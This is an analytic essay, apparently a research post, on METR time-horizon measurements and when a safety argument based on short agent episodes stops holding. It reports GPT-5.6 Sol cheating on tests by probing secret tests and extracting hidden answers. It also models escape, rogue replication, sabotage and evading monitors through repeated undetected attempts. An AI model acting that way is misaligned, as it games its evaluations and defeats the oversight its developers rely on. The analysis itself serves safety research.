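In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

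METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs. The last column shows how much earlier the expiry date would be than if cheating attempts counted as failures, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Effect on the expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 10 months earlier |
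| Count as successes | over 270 hours | | over 16 months earlier |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far longer than any task in the suite.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This probably makes the measured horizon too short, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably makes the horizon too long, at least as a measure of sustained work, because copying an answer out of hidden code can be quick even when the task is long. Cheating still matters to the short-episode argument, because an agent acting against its developers would have no reason to follow the rules. But it matters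 more for the failure threshold *T* than for *h*. If an agent can find a shortcut through the hardest step of a dangerous project, that step will take less time than an estimate based on honest work would suggest.

METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a developer's own test of the same model could give a different horizon.

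METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to assess one model when the main test fails, but it means that the 11-hour reading is not fresh evidence that the trend continued. The table at the start of this section also doesn't show that Sol was weaker than Opus 4.6, since the difference between 11 and 12 hours is tiny compared with either model's interval.

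### What TH2 added, and the errors in human times

By spring 2026 the ceiling was a well-known problem. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In an evaluation published in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular AI research competition.

TH2 followed in November. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, some of which test judgment. The longer tasks should reduce how much METR relies on extrapolating beyond its data when it reports a horizon of about a week.

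The drawback is that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, as Faisal reports. The long tasks in TH1.1 already had this problem, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. (Across all of TH1.1, Fithian puts the share of tasks without a usable measured time at 29%.) Timing people on long tasks is expensive. To time four people on a single 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for up to 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the four might fail.

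An estimated time can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from HCAST, the collection that makes up most of TH1.1. METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks and 10 hours for the hard version.

Barry measured the typical size of such errors using tasks that had both an estimate and timed attempts. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of about three. By Barry's figures, the average of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

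Errors in guessed task times inflate horizons even if people guess too high as often as too low, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated. An agent that passes them gets credit for more hours than it should. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to the case with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%. The method is shaky, and Barry couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. As a simpler check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

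The correction for failed human attempts instead raises horizons, by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If the two corrections multiply, a 30% reduction and a 40% increase nearly cancel out. That is a reason to keep METR's central value, though it's weak evidence that the value is right.

Neither correction would fix a bias that affects all the human times, such as the error that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in the same reanalysis. Such a bias barely changes the doubling time, because it shifts the horizons of old and new agents by about the same factor. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon halves, and the number of doublings between any two agents stays the same.

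This reassurance is weaker for TH2. If METR timed people on the short tasks and estimated times for the long ones, as it mostly did in TH1.1, an error in the estimates affects the newest agents much more than the old ones. Such an error could distort both *h* and the trend.

### Models that METR has not measured

METR's public series includes horizons only for publicly released models. METR publishes a horizon once the model is out and it is confident in the estimate. Running and checking an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models, and its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

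Developers may have better models that they haven't released, and outsiders learn little about them. METR got extensive access to Anthropic for its October 2026 assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how far ahead the internal models were.

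The effect on the date is simple to calculate if unreleased models follow the same trend and are *m* months ahead. Their horizon is then *h* × 2^(*m*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time, and the expiry date comes earlier by

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(2^{m/D}\right) = m$$

If unreleased models are three months ahead of released ones, the estimated date moves three months earlier, whatever the doubling time. For automated AI research, the unreleased models are the ones that matter, because the developer would use them to do the research.

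### Choosing a starting value

Anyone who wants to calculate an expiry date can set the starting value as follows:

1. Take the central value from the best measured agent on the newest suite, provided that the suite has plenty of tasks longer than the reading. The November 2026 update gives about 40 hours.
2. Put a range around it. Barry says the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling. The shared timing error of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If the two are independent, they combine to √(1² + 1.2²), or about 1.6 doublings, which is a factor of three. The range is then roughly 13 to 120 hours.
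3. Record the agent's release date and count from it. If METR publishes a horizon two months after the release, counting from publication makes the expiry date two months too late.
4. State how the evaluator scored cheating. If the agent cheated often on long tasks, calculate a second date with those attempts left out, and treat a large gap between the two dates as a sign that the horizon is not known.

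The factor of three comes from studies of TH1.1. TH2 relies more on estimated times, so it is better to treat 13 to 120 hours as the narrowest reasonable range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from 13 hours instead of 40 moves the expiry date about six months later, and starting from 120 moves it about six months earlier.

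## Estimating how fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimates of the doubling time *D* range from about three to seven months. Most of the difference comes from which agents METR includes.

Kwa and colleagues estimate *D* by regression. They plot the logarithm of each frontier agent's horizon against its release date and find the straight line that comes closest to the points, which means the line that makes the squared vertical distances add up to as little as possible:

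$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

Here *d* is the release date in months and *b* is the number of doublings per month, so *D* is 1/*b*. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially.

Suppose three agents, released six months apart, have horizons of 1, 2 and 8 hours. The base-2 logarithms are 0, 1 and 3, and the best line through them rises by a quarter of a doubling per month, so *D* is four months. Using only the first two agents gives six months, and using only the last two gives three. All three calculations are correct, but they differ because growth sped up halfway through and each one averages over a different period.

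A short window follows recent growth more closely, but it contains fewer agents, and they are closer together in time. If agents come out at a steady rate and scatter randomly around the line, the error in *b* depends on the window's length *W* roughly as

$$\text{error in } b \;\propto\; W^{-3/2}$$

Halving the window therefore makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain.

### What each window gives

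Kwa and colleagues first published a doubling time in March 2025, estimating about seven months from 170 tasks and 13 frontier models released since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the exact figure as 212 days. The current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues uses 12 frontier models, from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. METR repeated the estimate with TH1.1 in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues did so with TH2 in November.

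| Window | Tasks and agents | Doubling time | Interval | Four doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 170 tasks, 12 frontier models | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 27 months |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.1, plus older results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 196 days | | 26 months |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 17 months |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | | 12 months |
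| November 2026 update | TH2, public models | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 14 months |

The middle three rows come from the same analysis, in which METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on TH1.1. Eleven of those models were state of the art when they came out. Starting the window in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time.

The choice of tasks also matters, though less. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on TH1.1. The new tasks lowered the horizons of older agents and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the original suite gives 5.7 doublings and TH1.1 gives 6.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, and that both results are reasonable measurements of slightly different quantities.

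Very short windows are close to useless for estimating the doubling time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 12 hours, up from 5.3, which gives a doubling time of about two months. But from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon didn't grow at all. Even a whole year can be ambiguous. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time during 2024 at around 185 days, while Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from the 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues say they have little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it contains only seven frontier models.

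But a window can also be too long. In mid-January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and the November reading was about 40 hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above their long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). They also revised their estimate of growth since 2023, from within 11% of the long-run rate in the first version of the paper to about 20% faster in the current one.

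The November estimate fits the individual readings reasonably well. Opus 4.5, which METR first measured in December 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1. Eleven months later, the best agents reached about 40 hours. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, although the two readings come from different suites.

METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long tasks take, which may make growth in the horizon look slower than it is. More than half of the human attempts at the longest tasks often fail, so the newest agents' horizons are understated the most. Kwa and colleagues say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement for this reason. The errors in guessed task times described earlier inflate the newest horizons, so the net effect on *D* is unclear.

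### Whether growth is exponential

The regression assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. METR compared this with two other curves, using models released up to March 2025. In a linear fit, the horizon grows by the same number of hours each year. In a hyperbolic fit, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential curve fitted the data much better than either.

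METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. It rejected that curve because nothing in the data showed growth slowing. When only the early part of a logistic curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

This comparison rules out a hyperbola for those years, but not a milder acceleration in which each doubling is, say, 10% shorter than the last. In the TH1.1 results, the doubling time gets shorter as the window starts later, which fits either this milder acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the 89 days METR found for 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence for a single change, because November's interval is wide and the task suite is new.

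The definition of a horizon also gives a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. A person with enough time can work on a project of almost any length, so an AI agent with every skill that people use to stay on course would have a horizon with no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues accept that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

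This argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends, and "infinite" is less clear than it looks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks. They had expected around eight hours, the longest they paid anyone to work on a task. By either figure, an agent as good as these people would get a finite horizon on METR's test.

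How much the shape matters depends on how far away the threshold is. The next table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach three of the thresholds discussed earlier, if it starts at 40 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months.

| Failure threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 330 hours | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2,000 hours | 16 | 20 | 26 |

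For a threshold a few doublings away, the shape of the curve matters much less than the choice of window. The shape starts to matter for projects that take a year or more. On the accelerating curve, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, which is ten times the first doubling time.

### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

Even a perfectly straight line on METR's plot might not describe steady progress in ability. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen replaced METR's assumption about difficulty with a flexible curve *f*, the same for all agents. In their simpler model, the odds that an agent succeeds at a task of human length *t* are given by

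$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

where α is the agent's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method is roughly the special case in which *f* is a straight line. As explained earlier, the fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

The window that starts in 2023 begins with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes is in this flat stretch. Agents just beyond GPT-4 could gain many minutes of horizon from a small gain in ability. One might therefore expect the 131-day figure to exaggerate how fast ability was growing.

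More reassuringly, when Fithian and Nguyen plotted ability itself and rescaled it, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the pair's own corrected horizons were. They attribute this to METR's straight line smoothing over the flat stretch, which means METR's plot may in effect be tracking ability. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their model doesn't use release dates, so the upward trend is an empirical finding and not a product of the method.

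Extending the line beyond the data means converting future ability back into hours. That requires knowing *f* for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where nobody has measured it. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in advance to expect the straight part of the curve to continue for longer tasks. Suppose ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. Above 40 hours, the horizon will then double every 1.8 months if difficulty rises half as fast with each doubling of human time, or every 7.2 months if it rises twice as fast.

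Cotra argues that people can divide most long projects into pieces, which is a reason to expect the flatter curve. A six-month project may be little harder than a two-week one for an agent that can plan and keep notes. The steeper curve would follow if long projects are full of mistakes that only show up months later.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" then depends on what one plots. This is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a measure of intelligence. It matters less for the date calculation, which only needs the horizon and the threshold to be in the same units. Hours are an arbitrary scale of ability, but they suit this calculation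 because the short-episode argument is about hours.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

AI may already be speeding up the research that improves it. Agents write code and run experiments, which lets researchers test more ideas and build better agents sooner. If this multiplies the horizon's growth rate by *g*, the doubling time falls from *D* to *D*/*g*.

The best evidence is METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. The assessment drew partly on an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR cited no decisive evidence for what caused the acceleration.

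METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

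They also point out that a 1.7-fold speedup of progress is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's time, so faster staff alone would speed up progress by less. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to strengthen as AI automates more of the work, which would make *g* grow over time.

The index can also be read as a jump followed by a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is a quick refit of a graph with few points, but the distinction matters for estimating the expiry date, because a jump brings the date forward once by a fixed number of months, while a steeper slope shortens every future doubling.

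The measured horizons don't yet show that the pace has doubled. Dividing the 89 days that METR found for 2024 and 2025 by 1.9 gives about a month and a half, which is below November's interval. This may be because the index doesn't rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon, or because the gains appeared first in models that Anthropic hasn't released. A regression that includes agents from before October 2025 would also average the old pace with the new. Halving *D* because of the assessment would be premature until METR has measured more agents.

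Training agents specifically for long tasks could also make the horizon double faster. Kwa and colleagues expected both this and automated research to speed up the trend.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Much of the growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could scale this up very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so forever.

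Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning takes 5% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total training compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share would reach about 31% after two years and 78% after three. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the total. If the horizon doubled faster for a while because this share was rising, the doubling time could return to about seven months.

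The evidence so far doesn't show this happening. November's estimate is a little slower than the one for 2024 and 2025, but its interval easily includes the earlier figure. Reinforcement learning may also have had a smaller effect than the story suggests. ryan_greenblatt had thought that scaling it up might bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but horizons doubled around every 135 days that year, perhaps 50% faster than the historical pace, with no very large jumps. If big increases in reinforcement learning didn't cause a jump, the end of those increases may not cause a sharp slowdown.

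Total computing power could also grow more slowly, because each further increase requires more money, chips and electricity. Kwa and colleagues say that limits on compute scaling could slow the trend, though better algorithms could partly offset this. The feedback loop described above would help improve algorithms but would do much less to increase the supply of chips, so a shortage of compute could limit the loop as well.

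The trend may also continue but apply to less and less of what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these areas automatically, which makes the areas well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, where models had no outside tools, but there was too little earlier data to be confident of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are growing far more slowly than METR's trend implies.

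### Estimates that don't rely on METR's suites

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix them. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days they got from their own tasks for similar models. They suspect the difference comes from the time estimates, because the estimators seem to have guessed too low for the easiest bugs, compared with how long METR's contractors took. Low guesses reduce the measured horizons of weak agents, which mostly solve easy bugs, and so make later growth look faster. This result is therefore better evidence that growth was exponential than of how fast it was.

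The BRIDGE method requires timing far fewer people. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. It can then estimate how long a new task would take a person from model performance alone. It finds that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure.

BRIDGE is a useful check on METR's timing of individual tasks, but it isn't fully independent because it still needs human times to set the scale. It assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and Fithian and Nguyen found that this doesn't hold for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Because BRIDGE covers earlier models, it can't show whether growth has sped up since.

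*Think Fast* instead measures the horizons of models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons double roughly once a year, a far slower rate than any of METR's estimates.

This matters for a separate safety argument. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor it for harmful plans. If a model can't carry out a long plan without writing it down, it can't easily hide one. This argument also has a horizon and a failure threshold, both measured by how long a person would take to do the work that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The same formula estimates when the argument will stop holding, using a doubling time of 12 months. Four doublings would take four years, compared with 14 months at METR's latest rate.

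The slower growth doesn't guarantee a later date, because the horizon for unwritten reasoning might start closer to its threshold. With slower growth, an error in the threshold also shifts the date by more. A threshold that is ten times too high puts the date 12 months too late if *D* is 3.6 months, but 40 months too late if *D* is a year. The argument could also fail well before that date if models learned to write reasoning that misleads the people monitoring it, or if developers built models that do more of their reasoning unwritten.

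When an agent works alone on a project for several days, the two arguments can support each other. Its 40-hour horizon may no longer be short enough to rule out a dangerous project, but if it has to write notes and plans to complete work of that length, a monitor has many chances to notice what it is doing.

### Choosing a doubling time

A reasonable central value for the doubling time uses the newest task suite and the shortest window that still includes about ten frontier agents. Ten is a rule of thumb. Kwa and colleagues distrusted their own trend with seven agents, and METR's estimate for the period since 2023, with no more than 11 state-of-the-art models, had an interval of roughly 20% on either side. For now, the best choice is the November estimate of 3.6 months, which also comes from the same suite as the 40-hour starting value, so the horizon and its growth rate are based on the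 same set of tasks.

The published interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months is too narrow for a forecast because it describes past growth. The slow end should extend to seven months, the long-run doubling time, because growth could return to that rate if the gains from reinforcement learning run out. A fast end of about two months is enough for thresholds a few doublings away. It allows for the current pace to almost double, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to a threshold of 330 hours would then take 11 months, with a range of 6 to 21.

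For thresholds beyond about 1,000 hours, a constant doubling time *D* is no longer a cautious assumption, so it is worth calculating a second date that assumes each doubling takes less time than the last.

You can usually tell when a window is badly chosen. If the last three or four agents are all above the line, as o3 and its successors were above the line that starts in 2019, the window is too long and the forecast will be too late. If removing the first or last agent changes *D* by more than about a fifth, the window is too short. A trend that steepens exactly where the evaluator changed its tasks, or where guessed human times replace measured ones, is also suspicious. Evaluators can check this by running some older agents on the new tasks to see whether the bend is still there.

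## Choosing the success rate that matters

Most of the horizons and thresholds so far have used a 50% success rate. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate, and there is no safety reason to prefer it. An agent running a company's payroll needs to succeed almost every time, but an agent trying to break out of a test environment needs to succeed only once. If nobody notices its failures, it can try a hundred times.

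Changing the success rate requires a curve that relates success to task length. METR's curve, rearranged from the form given earlier, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

with *h* the 50% horizon and β the slope, as before. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the bracket is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which corresponds to a β of 1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

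Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This would happen if a task were a long chain of small steps and one bad step ruined the whole. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. In symbols,

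$$p = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever the agent.

To find how far the expiry date moves, count the doublings between the two horizons and multiply by the doubling time *D*. On METR's curve the shift is

$$\frac{D}{\beta}\,\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with a negative result meaning an earlier date. The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and compares each rate with 50%.

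| Success rate required | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 months later | 24 months later | 30 months later |
| 90% | 10 months later | 11 months later | 14 months later |
| 80% | 6 months later | 7 months later | 9 months later |
| 10% | 6 months earlier | 11 months earlier | 14 months earlier |
| 1% | 10 months earlier | 24 months earlier | 30 months earlier |

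Even the modest step from a 50% to an 80% success rate matters more than the usual error bars on a horizon, which METR puts at about a factor of two in each direction, or 3.6 months. The curves differ most for rare successes (the bottom row), which complicates a safety argument.

### What happens after a failure

Take automated AI research first, since it looks like the case where reliability should matter most. A researcher can throw away a failed run and start another, as long as checking is cheap. Suppose that checking one attempt takes a fraction *r* of the time the work would take by hand, and that attempts succeed independently with probability *p*. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get one success, so the speedup is at most

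$$\frac{p}{r}$$

With perfect success, this is the 1/*r* limit described earlier. If checking takes a twentieth of the original time, agents that succeed half the time can make the researcher ten times faster. If it takes a tenth, which METR thinks is too low for some areas, the same agents give only a fivefold speedup, and even perfect agents give only a tenfold one. A researcher who wants a larger speedup than that has to leave most of the work unchecked, and then the agents need to be right nearly every time.

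Whether agents can do a long project in pieces also depends on whether anything catches their failures. Cotra suggested that agents able to do 80-hour tasks "consistently" could handle projects of any size. Suppose a project has twelve such pieces, nobody checks them, and one failure spoils the result. For an even chance of finishing, each piece has to succeed with probability 0.5^(1/12), or 94%. On METR's curve with a β of 1, a 94% horizon of 80 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1,350 hours, which is longer than the whole project. Splitting up the work therefore gains nothing unless something catches the failed pieces and redoes them. With good checks, a 50% horizon of 80 hours might be enough. The 50% horizons needed with and without checks differ by about four doublings, or 15 months.

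For a harmful attempt that an agent can repeat in secret, the required rate is much lower. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An agent with a 10% success rate on a task has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. With a 1% success rate it needs 69 attempts, which is very few for software that a company runs in thousands of copies.

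Failures usually leave traces, though. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and stops the agent for good. Each attempt then ends in success, in discovery, or in an unnoticed failure after which the agent tries again. If it keeps trying for as long as it can, the chance *P* that it eventually succeeds is

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

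An agent's odds of succeeding before getting caught are its odds on a single attempt divided by *d*. When people notice every failure, *d* is 1 and the agent effectively gets one attempt. When they notice one failure in ten, an agent with a 9% success rate per attempt has an even chance overall. At a β of 1, noticing only one failure in ten brings the expiry date forward by 12 months, and noticing one in a hundred brings it forward by 24. Better monitoring of failed attempts therefore delays the expiry date by a calculable amount, even though it doesn't change the horizon.

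An even chance of catastrophe is also an absurdly high risk to accept. If *P* is now the largest chance that people would tolerate, the total shift in the date is

$$\frac{D}{\beta}\left(\log_2\frac{P}{1-P} + \log_2 d\right)$$

With a β of 1, a tolerated risk of 1% and perfect detection, the date comes forward by 24 months. If people notice only half of the failures, it comes forward by another 3.6 months. If METR's curve still holds for tasks a hundred times longer than the horizon, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 1% chance of completing a task of 3,960 hours, nearly two working years, and the argument would already have failed at every threshold discussed so far. However, there is no data on tasks that far beyond the horizon.

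A single kind of harm can involve more than one success rate. In rogue replication, an agent's early attempts to copy itself elsewhere might look like ordinary network errors, so a low success rate could be enough. Once it has escaped, one slip can lead investigators to it. Even with a 99% chance of avoiding such slips each week, it has only a 59% chance of lasting a year. In sabotage, by contrast, an agent may lose nothing by failing, because a planted flaw that doesn't work looks much like any other bug.

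### Why retries help less than they seem to

The formulas above assume that attempts are independent, which is false for agents. As described earlier, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and another third on none.

Suppose that on the remaining third, each run succeeds half the time. One attempt at a random task then succeeds with probability 50%, as it should near the horizon. Four attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%, compared with 94% if attempts were independent, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. The chance of four successes in a row is 35%, compared with 6% under independence.

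Fithian and Nguyen found that when agents ran the same task several times in METR's public data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the fitted curve predicts, only about 60% of cases would be unanimous. A customer-service test shows the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts in a row. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time.

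*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes in a row instead of one shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, averaged over models. If runs were independent, each would need an 84% success rate to give a 50% chance of four successes in a row, which on METR's curve would shorten the horizon by a factor of 5 to 8. Demanding repeated success therefore delays the date by about 4 months, instead of the 9 to 11 months that independent runs would imply.

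A 10% success rate on projects of some length might mean that the agent fails nine times out of ten at each project, or it might equally mean that it reliably completes one project in ten. In the second case, limiting the number of attempts gives almost no protection. If the agent can do a dangerous project, its first attempt may well succeed, and a monitor that relies on failures would have none to detect. If it can't, a thousand retries may only give people more chances to notice what it is doing.

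There are two reasons not to rely on the tasks that agents "never" solve. First, METR now launches six runs for each task, and an agent with a success rate as high as 39% would still fail all six about one time in twenty. With thousands of attempts, an agent could succeed at a task it failed in all six runs. Second, an agent can change its approach. If it has ten different routes to the same goal, and each has a one-in-three chance of being a route it can always complete, there is a 98% chance that at least one works. The true figure is lower because the routes probably share some obstacles, but switching plans should still help far more than repeating one.

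### Whether agents get worse as a task goes on

Ord meant the half-life as a starting assumption, and it was clear from the beginning that the people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

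In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes with time:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When κ is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but κ didn't improve with size.

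Ord accepted the correction less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because κ was below 1 for every model. Better fit alone would not have been convincing, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. If the correction is right, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

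But a failure rate that falls across tasks may not fall within any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each. Its overall success rate is 73% at 1 hour, 36% at 8 hours and 25% at 16 hours. The agent appears to fail at a rate of 27% an hour during the first hour, but only about 4% an hour between 8 and 16 hours. The apparent rate falls because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by 8 hours, leaving almost only easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

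Within a task, the failure rate rises over time if a parameter *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Zhao proved that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, METR's curve with slope β is compatible with every *k* from β upward. For a β of 0.8, that includes failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise steeply. More data of the same sort can't show which is right, because they all produce exactly the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant failure rate and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, close to what Hamilton and Ord had taken as evidence of a falling failure rate.

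Running the same task more than once can settle it, under some assumptions. Suppose the agent's chance of succeeding at one particular task is

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}$$

where *Z* is how hard this task is for its length and *s* sets the scale. The chance that two independent runs of that task both succeed is *p*², which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/*k*) times longer would double it too. So the curve for two successes in a row is the ordinary curve with every task stretched by 2^(1/*k*), whatever the mix of difficulties. With a constant failure rate, needing two successes is just like doubling the length of the task. If the shift is smaller than that, failure rates rise within tasks. The factor of 2.3 for four successes implies a *k* of about 1.6.

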